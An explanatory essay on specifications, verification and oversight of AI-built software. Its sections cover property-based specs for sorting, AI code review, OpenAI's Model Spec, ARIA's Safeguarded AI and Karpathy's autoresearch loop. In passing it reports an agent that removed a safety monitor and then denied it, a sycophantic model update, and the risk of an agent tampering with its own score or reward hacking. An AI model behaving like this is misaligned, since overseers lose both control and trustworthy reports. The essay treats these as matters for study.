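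The essay also describes two obstacles that faster proving does not remove. A complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program itself. A verified core also still has to exchange data with unverified databases, caches and third-party libraries.

The right amount of specification depends on the task, and more is not always better. The O'Reilly contributor who describes the oracle recommends a goal, a few examples and clear acceptance criteria for a small task, and much more detail for predictable work such as converting data between formats. For exploratory work, he would specify limits rather than results. When agents hand work to one another, they need the strictest contracts, because the second agent treats the first one's misunderstanding as fact. If a design document still describes parts of the program that no longer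 exist, an agent may try to follow both the document and the code.

### Specifying a sort

Even a programming task as simple as sorting a list of whole numbers is easy to specify incorrectly. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates property-based testing with a test that fails if any item in the output is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list will pass, however many random inputs the tool tries. The essay's two conventional tests would catch that program, since one of them checks that [1, 3, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3].

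The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own. This is what each version allows when the input is [2, 1, 2]:

| Specification | A wrong output that it accepts |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| …and has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| …and contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 2] |
| The output is in ascending order, and every value appears in it exactly as often as in the input | None |

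The last version consists of two conditions:

out[i] ≤ out[i+1] for every position i except the last

count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v

Together, these requirements allow only one output list for a given input, because the smallest value has to come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, followed by the next smallest, and so on.

A wrong program can still pass a careless test. Suppose the test runs the program first and then compares the counts of values in the input and output. A program could delete everything from the input list and return an empty list, and the counts would match. The test has to compare the output with a copy of the input made before the program runs.

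The two conditions also leave out speed. A program could meet them by trying every possible order until it found an ascending one. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. If the items are employees sorted by age, the conditions also allow two 40-year-olds to appear in either order. That may not matter, but someone who had already alphabetized the list would probably expect people of the same age to stay in alphabetical order.

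### Finding the gaps

A person or an agent can look for such gaps by writing an obviously wrong program, such as one that returns nothing, and running the checker on it. If the checker accepts the program, the program is a *counterexample*, and the specification needs another condition. Ordinary tests can reveal gaps on a smaller scale when somebody works out a few answers by hand and confirms that the specification accepts them and rejects slightly wrong ones.

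Restating a formal condition in plain words can also help. The first attempt at specifying sorting becomes "no item in the output is larger than the one after it". This wording makes it easier to see that the condition omits the input, so an output unrelated to the input could satisfy it.

The O'Reilly contributor suggests having a second agent check a draft specification, before anyone writes code, for contradictions, omitted failure cases and ways to meet the written criteria while defeating their purpose. An agent that faithfully follows a flawed specification can produce a coherent program that passes all its tests, and repairing that program later means taking apart both the code and the reasoning behind it.

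People may need more help than a counterexample provides. Chechik and colleagues' report includes a talk by Alcino Cunha on a large study of students learning Alloy, a formal specification language. When a student's specification is wrong, the teaching tool draws a counterexample, which is a situation that the specification handles wrongly. Cunha's team compared this with other kinds of hint. None of the other hints improved what students retained, and only showing exactly where the error was improved their immediate performance. Experienced engineers may do better, but a company that relies on people to review specifications should not assume that showing them a failure is enough.

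Agents can also write the specification, but early results were poor. At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented preliminary findings from an exercise in designing search-and-rescue drones. His team gave people and several arrangements of AI agents the same objectives and constraints. The agents' documents were well formed, but the agents fixed details too early, lost track of context and built later parts on earlier misunderstandings. Castillo-Effen calls these documents "specifictions" because they looked like specifications but did not function as them. The talk's published summary gives no error rate, and the agents date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

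Even a capable agent can misread a request, and if it writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three will contain the same mistake. For example, if it takes "sort" to mean "sort and remove duplicates", every check will pass even though the code is wrong. A person can expose the mistake by writing down that [2, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 2], so a few handwritten examples are valuable even when AI does everything else.

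### What AI code reviewers catch

Somebody still has to look for faults that no specification covers, and companies increasingly give this job to AI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive.

The *precision* of such a reviewer is the share of its comments that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of real faults that it finds. Trębacz explains that asking GPT-5 for every possible issue gave high recall and low precision, while asking only for serious bugs did the opposite. Extra training raised precision well above the base model's, and access to the whole codebase, rather than only the changed lines, also helped.

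OpenAI's rule for when a comment is worth making is roughly that its expected benefit should exceed its cost. If p is the chance that the comment is right, the rule is

p × (cost of the fault) > (cost of checking the comment) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour and that acting on a false alarm wastes another half hour. A fault that would take ten hours to repair later is worth raising if it has more than about a 10% chance of being real. For a fault that would take one hour to repair, the chance has to be above 67%. A good reviewer should therefore report possible serious bugs even when unsure, but raise style problems only when fairly confident.

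The approval rate is closer to a measure of precision than of recall, since nobody can react to a comment that the reviewer never made. Even as a measure of precision it is rough, because people can misjudge comments. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge them found this hard for code that was not their own, and Trębacz sometimes dismissed a comment and discovered after an hour's work that it was right. Measuring recall would require code changes whose faults are already known, for example because someone planted them.

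Trębacz reports that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to release. She also warns that Codex both wrote and reviewed the code, so it might write in ways its own review would miss. Another weakness she mentions is that the reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. A written specification would help with this by giving the reviewer something to compare the code with.

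*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, which is about 300,000 words a week at the report's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

Employees responded by turning to what the report calls "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, puts the share of meta-work at 22%, up from 10%. An automatic classifier produced the figure from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. It counted planning and reviewing for other agents and monitoring them, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how to work, so the share that went to checking agents' work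 must have been lower than 22%.

The same study compared code written by agents with code written by hand, matched by employee, month and part of the codebase. Staff later deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. This is good evidence that the agents' code had no more of the faults people notice. If staff read the agents' code less carefully, though, it could contain more unnoticed faults.

### Is a detailed specification just code?

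The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez thinks specification-driven development cannot save the effort it is supposed to save. She argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, March 2026) that any document precise enough to produce a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it. If she is right, reviewing the document will be no easier than reviewing the program.

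Her main example is Symphony, a tool from OpenAI that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes its specification and invites people to have an agent build the tool from it. The document lists database fields one by one, includes passages of near-code, and states that after failed attempt number n the program should wait

min(10,000 × 2^(n−1), 300,000) milliseconds

before trying again. The waits are therefore 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and five minutes from then on. A reviewer who wants to know whether this is sensible has the same work to do whether the formula appears in a specification or in a program.

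Gonzalez also asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it created a blank repository and made no progress on a sample task. A single attempt doesn't show whether the specification or Claude Code was at fault, and coding agents have improved a great deal since March. Her other example, which doesn't depend on AI, is YAML, a common format for configuration files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and official tests, yet most programs that read it do not fully conform to the specification.

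She complains that Symphony's specification is already a sixth as long as the code. But reading the specification instead of the code would still save a reviewer a lot of time. If a line of each took equally long to read, a six-hour review would take one hour. The real saving is probably smaller, because each line of a specification contains more decisions.

The stronger reply to her is that the statements of some properties are far shorter than any program that has them. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines, and its proof takes 17 million. The two conditions for sorting apply equally to a ten-line program and to one with hundreds of lines of optimizations. In both cases, a simple relation determines which answers are correct, however complicated the method of finding them.

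By contrast, no principle determines that Symphony's first waiting time should be ten seconds, so the specification has to include the number. Much business software consists of decisions like this about prices, deadlines, exceptions and screen layouts. Gonzalez is largely right about this kind of software, and a complete specification for it will not be much shorter than the code.

An overseer doesn't always need a complete specification. "No customer can see another customer's invoices" applies to every screen of a billing system, whatever the prices and layouts are. A system that shows nobody any invoices also satisfies it, but that gap does little harm because customers will quickly complain about missing invoices. A leak could go unnoticed for months. Short specifications are therefore most useful for faults that users would not report.

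A short property can also give false confidence. A natural requirement for encryption software is that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. A program that leaves every message unchanged meets this requirement. The important requirement is secrecy, and defining what an eavesdropper must be unable to learn takes far more care.

Gonzalez also objects to how people will use specifications in practice. Writing one used to be a way to make engineers think before they built anything. Companies that adopt specifications to go faster will push people to write them quickly, or to let AI write them, and that thinking will disappear. The O'Reilly contributor who favours specification-driven development partly agrees, saying the industry has lost much of its knowledge of how to write good specifications. He expects teams to revise them repeatedly as tests fail and customers clarify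 what they want. That takes time, so a company that counts only the hours saved on coding will overestimate its gains.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

People also write specifications for the AI models themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. It is written in ordinary prose, and after an overview, most of it consists of instructions addressed directly to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it is formal only in the sense of being official.

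On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

- **Faithfulness to human intent**, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimization** means keeping to firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable results of an action.
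- **Honesty and transparency** mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is unsure.
- **Human agency** means helping people to make informed choices of their own and carry them out.
- **Care** means taking account of everyone affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

One of these values alone would be as easy to satisfy as the first sorting specification. A model that refused every request would do very little harm, just as a program that always returned an empty list would never return one that was out of order. Also requiring faithfulness to intent rules out that model. But these values often conflict, unlike the two conditions for sorting, and when they do, no model can fully satisfy them all.

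A *chain of command* settles some conflicts. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which previously belonged to the highest level.

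The document relies on judgement for everything else. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations their instructions don't address. The new text warns models against following instructions only literally, and equally against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

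OpenAI can still test parts of this. Grove said in 2025 that every clause of the Model Spec had an identifier linked to a file of difficult prompts. In a training method called *deliberative alignment*, the model answers such prompts, a second model grades each answer against the written policy, and training adjusts the first model's weights based on the scores. Because the target of this feedback loop is written in prose, a grader that interprets a clause wrongly will train the first model to make the same error.

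The loop also depends on the choice of prompts. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October update is that many of the document's own examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Using test prompts with the same fault would be like testing a sorting program only on lists that are already in order, which a program that does nothing would pass.

The Model Spec has been useful even when a model broke it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The Spec already had a section against this, so people could call the behaviour a fault by the company's own standard, and OpenAI withdrew the update. However, OpenAI had released the update despite the rule, and it has since released other models that don't fully comply. It admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the October update, the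 company disclosed that an OpenAI agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### The five questions for specified software

1. **Who writes the target?** Ideally the people who know what the software is for, though an agent often drafts it. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with it.
2. **What measures the output?** Tests, contracts and proofs for whatever the specification covers, and AI or human reviewers for the rest. For the Model Spec, the main instrument is another model reading prose.
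3. **What decides acceptance?** A failed test can block a change automatically. A passed test is only as good as the specification behind it, so somebody has to decide that it covers enough, and in many teams nobody has clearly been given that decision.
4. **What can be undone?** A team can restore old code in minutes. An error in the specification is harder to remove, because the code, the tests and other agents' work may all have followed it. Neither kind of repair recalls an invoice that went to the wrong customer.
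5. **What is left for people to judge?** What the software should do, which of its faults users would never notice, and, for a model, whether it read its instructions reasonably in a case that nobody had foreseen.

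## The Safeguarded AI proposal for the physical world

A program that controls part of an electricity grid keeps the supply safe only if cables, batteries and customers respond to its commands as expected. Unlike a proof that a sorting program meets its specification, a proof that the supply will stay safe has to start from a description of how that part of the physical world behaves.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of methods for doing this. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, took up the idea the same year, and its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million to spend on it. Under the original plan, a powerful AI system would design a narrower one for a particular job, such as balancing a grid,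 and supply a proof that the design was safe. Engineers would install the narrower system only if a separate checker accepted the proof, and nobody would need to understand how the system worked.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically what may happen after each action. The *specification* uses that model to define which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* calculates an upper limit on how likely the AI system is to cause an unacceptable outcome, and provides evidence that others can check.

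A world model can also represent ignorance. If a coin is fair, the model needs only one probability for heads. If nobody knows how biased the coin is, the model can include every probability from 40% to 60%, and the verifier has to check them all. The guarantee is then

P(the outcome violates the specification) ≤ δ, for every P in M(π)

Here π is the controller, M(π) is the set of probability distributions that the world model allows when π is used, and δ is the risk people have agreed to accept. In words, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most δ, no matter how the questions the model leaves open are resolved.

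The guarantee does not cover events that the model rules out or harms that the specification omits. It also does not show that the controller performs its task well, unless the specification requires that.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model, and a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited is level 3. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. OpenAI's Model Spec would be at level 2, which is for prose that an AI system interprets. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where a test can establish in finite time how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. Level 9 is a proved limit on the probability of failure.

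### Keeping the voltage between 220 and 240

Suppose a controller has to keep the voltage on a street between 220 and 240 volts. Every minute it reads the voltage v and makes a correction u. Customers then switch appliances on and off, which changes the voltage by some amount d. The world model is

next v = v + u + d, with d between −3 and 3

This model allows any pattern of demand that changes by no more than 3 volts in any one minute. It does not predict when people will boil a kettle. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment of human behaviour, which they call *nondeterminism*. The model includes everything people might do, without assigning probabilities.

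The specification is that every reading for a year lies between 220 and 240. The controller is a neural network that has learned to bring the voltage back towards 230. The verifier needs to prove only that the controller keeps v + u within 1 volt of 230 for every starting voltage from 220 to 240. Customers can then move the voltage by at most another 3 volts, so the next reading lies between 226 and 234. That is inside the band, so the same argument applies to every later minute. If the voltage starts the year inside the band, the chance of a violation under the model is zero.

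Testing, unlike the proof, gives a measured failure rate. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), which is not an ARIA project, describes a learned controller that kept voltages within limits in all but 0.05% of test cases. That rate applies to conditions like those in the tests, whereas the proof covers every starting voltage in the band and every pattern of demand that the model allows, including patterns nobody thought to test.

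The real street may not obey the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that always meets the specification under the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the chance of a change greater than 3 volts is one in a million each minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the formula guarantees only about a 59% chance of a year without a violation. The true chance of a violation-free year could be much higher, because only a change greater than 9 volts can push this controller out of the band.

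Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, notes that nuclear safety standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Meeting that standard with this formula would require ε to be below about one in 5 billion per minute, or one modelling error in 10,000 years. No street has records that long. Engineers could pool data from thousands of streets, but they would have to assume that the streets were similar.

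### When one of the three parts is wrong

If the specification is wrong, the result can be bad even when everything else works perfectly. A controller able to disconnect customers could keep the voltage steady by cutting everyone off. Residents would report that immediately, and engineers would add a requirement to supply power. But engineers might take years to notice a controller that always cut off the same poor neighbourhood first. Sensors would not raise an alarm, because the grid would be behaving as the model predicted.

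Sensors can help when the world model is wrong, but only if there is time to respond. Suppose a fault shuts down all the street's solar panels together and the voltage falls by 12 volts in a minute. The proof doesn't cover this case, and the voltage leaves the acceptable band before anything can respond. A fall of 5 volts would also break the model's assumption, but the voltage would stay within the band, so a *runtime monitor*, which compares readings with the model, could switch control to a simpler backup that relies on weaker assumptions. The system needs this backup because switching off a grid controller can itself be dangerous, like switching off the controls of a moving car.

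Operators need monitoring even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring is how they find out that the model no longer fits the world. This answers a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, who objected that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a controller for a limited period and then verifying it again. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the safety benefit comes from correcting the model at each renewal, since 365 daily approvals still have to cover the whole year.

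If the proof is wrong, the guarantee is void, although the controller may still be safe. Independent proof checkers make this the least likely of the three failures. A valid proof about the wrong thing is a more ordinary danger. For example, a company might retrain the neural network after verification and install the new version under the old certificate. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs in those cases could be correct, because the fault was in a model that omitted the hardware.

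### Agreeing on what counts as safe

For a grid, engineers already know most of the limits. Dalrymple describes experts working with AI to turn into equations requirements such as a minimum voltage or a certain number of minutes of backup power. Choosing δ is harder. A lower risk of blackouts means paying for more reserve power, and someone who depends on a home dialysis machine may want to pay more than a neighbour does.

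Dalrymple and colleagues think such limits should ideally come from collective deliberation. Society could state how many accidents of each size it would tolerate per year, and developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their calculations so that regulators and outsiders could challenge them. This is better than relying on a developer's assurance that its tests went well, provided the outsiders can read the specification.

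How to reach agreement is still a research question. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, calls for ways to let diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and for bargaining formulas that combine their preferences even when those are only partly known. Such a formula will not end the disagreement if the people who would lose under it reject it. ARIA has funded six teams, from fields such as economics, law and philosophy, to connect specifications with public values and governance.

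Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help draft specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates differ. Suppose one draft requires every reading to be between 220 and 240 volts, and another requires only that the ten-minute average be in that range. An AI system could find that one minute at 250 volts followed by nine at 230 would fail the first but pass the second. The engineers could then ask whether one minute at 250 volts would damage anyone's equipment, which is easier than comparing two formulas.

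Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit these with particular care. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. But if one AI system drafts the world model, the specification and the list of edge cases, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, just as it can when one agent writes both a program and its tests.

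### What ARIA has changed and built

Besides developing a few safe controllers, ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a *gatekeeper*, which would block any output that lacked an adequate proof. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that has no gatekeeper.

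The first big change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

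ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI in a safer form than a general chatbot. ARIA now thinks rapid progress has disproved its hypothesis that dangerous general-purpose models might not become openly available.

The physical projects already under way are continuing to their scheduled end. SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, studies how to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, grid operators have not adopted learned controllers for this job because the controllers lack safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid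 by adjusting their power use. It gives no proved safety bound for either. Another team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects to develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some had closed by September 2026. ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit.

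The programme is also paying £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page describes a further call that will fund teams to work in eight-week sprints while a central group of testers attacks each verified system. ARIA planned to finish reviewing the latest proposals by November 30.

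In early December 2026, ARIA's page about the programme contained no measured results from any of this work, such as a controller running on real equipment with a proved δ or a count of attacks that verified software had survived. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Cybersecurity results may come first because testers can attack software within weeks of its completion.

The move to cybersecurity makes the modelling much easier, because a chip's designers specify what each instruction does and no such specification exists for a heatwave. In 2025 Dalrymple proposed several demonstrations, including a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. The firewall could protect a grid from intruders without a model of the grid. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed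 of AI progress and not to any failure of physical modelling, but the more ambitious half of the original idea remains largely untested.

### The cost of proofs

Formal verification has a good record on a small scale. From 2012 to 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme that produced verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But such proofs took a great deal of work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

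Dalrymple and colleagues replied in 2024 that AI would do much of this work, and that developers could reuse specifications and methods. The first prediction has held up well, as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, so the labour of proving is no longer a strong objection in general.

It may still be hard to prove directly that a neural network controlling complicated equipment is safe. Ammann hopes to use *neural certificates*, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that the system is safe. In the street example, the range from 226 to 234 volts serves as the certificate. Once somebody proposes that range, a checker only has to confirm that the voltage enters it and cannot leave. A certificate for a national grid would involve thousands of quantities, and an AI system would have to learn it.

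### Modelling biology and people

Making proofs easier to produce does not provide the missing world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works at ARIA, replied that Dickson was wrong to think the approach promises a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. His reply is fair, but calculating that probability still requires a world model.

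Biology may be the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI system that checks whether a DNA sequence could help make something dangerous, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He pointed out that biologists cannot identify about 40% of the RNA in humans and recently found some that assembles itself in the gut for no known purpose.

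Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to this kind of objection. A model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible.

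The first two replies are sound, but a guarantee can become too weak to be useful. If the model of the street allowed changes of up to 12 volts, the verifier could no longer approve the controller, even if changes that large never happened. The third reply is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm, while an attacker only has to understand biology well enough for one plan to work.

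Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This narrower aim avoids much of the difficulty because it requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about a machine, but no theory of disease. Someone could still make a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list.

Human behaviour raises a similar problem. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a model that covers all of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model can treat electricity demand as nondeterministic because the size of a household's connection limits what it can draw, but nothing comparable limits how a person might respond to a sentence. If the model allows every response, the verifier has to reject every sentence, but if it allows only the likely ones, it may leave out the manipulation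 people worry about.

### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a controller cuts power to a street for an hour to prevent a citywide blackout. The residents are worse off than under the default, which is their normal supply. By this definition, the controller harmed them if it could have used a battery instead, but not if the only alternative was the blackout.

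This definition is precise, but people still have to make the difficult decisions when they choose the default and score the outcomes. If they set the default on a day of shortages to no power, then cutting off the street never counts as harm. The paper calls applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". Replacing harm with a simpler measure would invite reward hacking.

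The paper responds that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of their goals. This is only partly true, since OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is written in ordinary prose. The better reply is that many useful specifications do not mention harm, such as a voltage limit or a rule that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software of this kind, but does not think it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He argues that systems confined to tasks with proofs would be uncompetitive with systems that can do anything. ARIA's current programme is compatible with his view because it protects particular systems and leaves the safety of general AI models to other methods.

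### The five questions for a guaranteed safe system

1. **Who writes the target?** Engineers and regulators, with AI help and ideally after consulting the people who bear the risk. Whoever writes the world model has as much influence, because an omission there can hide a danger as effectively as a badly chosen limit.
2. **What measures the output?** A proof checker before installation, and sensors afterwards. The checker compares the controller with the model, and the sensors compare the model with the world.
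3. **What decides acceptance?** The checker can refuse a controller automatically. People have to decide that δ is low enough and that the model is good enough to use, and no proof can make the second decision for them.
4. **What can be undone?** Operators can switch to a backup and correct the model. They cannot reverse a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which Dalrymple links to at least eight deaths.
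5. **What is left for people to judge?** What the model might have left out, how much risk is worth paying to avoid, and which jobs are too poorly understood for a guarantee to mean much.

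## Autoresearch and the ratchet loop

Nobody can prove in advance that a change to a language model's training code will help, but anyone with a suitable computer can test it by training the model and measuring the result. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent repeats this cycle without supervision. Autoresearch is nearly the simplest kind of ratchet, so it is a good example for examining what a ratchet guarantees.

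### One file, one score, five minutes

Only three files matter, as Karpathy explains in *autoresearch* (2026). A person writes program.md, a page of instructions in ordinary English. The agent edits train.py, about 630 lines of code that define and train a small language model. The third file, prepare.py, contains the data preparation and the evaluation, and the agent must leave it alone. Each experiment has four steps:

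1. The agent changes something in train.py.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. The evaluation measures the model's loss on validation text, which is text kept out of training.
4. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the agent saves the change and builds on it. Otherwise it resets the code to the last saved version.

At five minutes each, the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The time limit keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's size, because a larger model gets through less text in the same time.

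The loss adds up −ln p over the validation text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The score is then

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Lower scores are better. A score of 0.72 is equivalent to giving each byte, typically one letter, a probability of about 61%. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison of models that split text into tokens differently.

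### 700 experiments and 20 changes

Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training language models cheaply. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells his results post, the agent tried about 700 changes, about 20 of which lowered the validation loss.

He then applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer model and switched to the measure used by the *nanochat* leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks versions by how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined benchmark score. The best time on March 4 was 2.02 hours, and the 20 changes reduced it by 11%, to 1.80 hours. RepoPilot lists a further autoresearch entry at 1.65 hours on March 14.

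A ratchet like this reduces how much work people have to review. At 45 minutes a change, they would need 525 hours to review all 700 experiments but only 15 hours to review the 20 that were kept.

Some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for tuning models automatically. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, quotes his reply that the older methods were far weaker because autoresearch has a language model "writing arbitrary code". Garry's List describes an early run that supports the critics, in which most of the changes the agent kept were adjustments to settings, such as halving the batch size or raising a learning rate. But the difference Karpathy describes matters for oversight, because an agent that writes arbitrary code might tamper with its own score, which a conventional tuning program cannot do when it only chooses from settings that a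 person has listed.

People can use the same loop outside machine learning wherever a score is quick to compute. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* applied it to a test where the goal is to reduce the number of cycles a simulated processor needs for a task. When the goal is to speed up ordinary programs, the loop must also check that their answers are still right. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), 16 agents each tried to speed up 32 programs, and a speed-up counted only if the program was still correct. Every agent produced at least 26 correct programs. Two Claude agents each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs, while the other 14 agents did so for 8 to 17.

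### How much human progress agents recover

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a direct comparison with human researchers. In one version, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the company ran 18 AI models on this contest without internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, so it recovered

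(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the human progress. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%, and four models recovered less than 10%. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. That limits what the agents contributed, but it also means that a human expert could still recognise their ideas.

Other measurements are less favourable to the agents. Prime Intellect also describes NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. They had only about 2.7 days, but time cannot be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 had recovered 41% of its gap after 24 hours. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a preliminary estimate in July that agents gave better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000.

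Agents do worse without a score to improve. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams working on open problems. The agent completed a lot of engineering work, but neither of its two papers made substantive progress, and experts rejected both. More capable models have come out since.

### Six improvements from nothing

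As in the hexagon-packing problem, the recorded score never gets worse, provided the evaluation is honest. But the model can get worse, because the same code scores slightly differently on each run. Training starts from random numbers, and GPUs add small variations.

Suppose the agent makes 700 changes that do nothing, such as renaming variables. Including the baseline, there are 701 scores, and they differ only by independent noise. The second score has a 1/2 chance of being the lowest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and the k-th has a 1/k chance, because each of the first k scores is equally likely to be the lowest. The baseline is always the first record, so the expected number of false improvements is

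(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701) − 1 ≈ 6.1

About four of the six records occur in the first 100 experiments. If the noise follows a bell curve, the final record will on average be about three standard deviations better than the baseline, even though the model is no better than before.

Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes, far more than noise would be likely to produce. The larger model's faster training is also good evidence that much of the gain was real. But that result is for all the changes together, so some may be useless.

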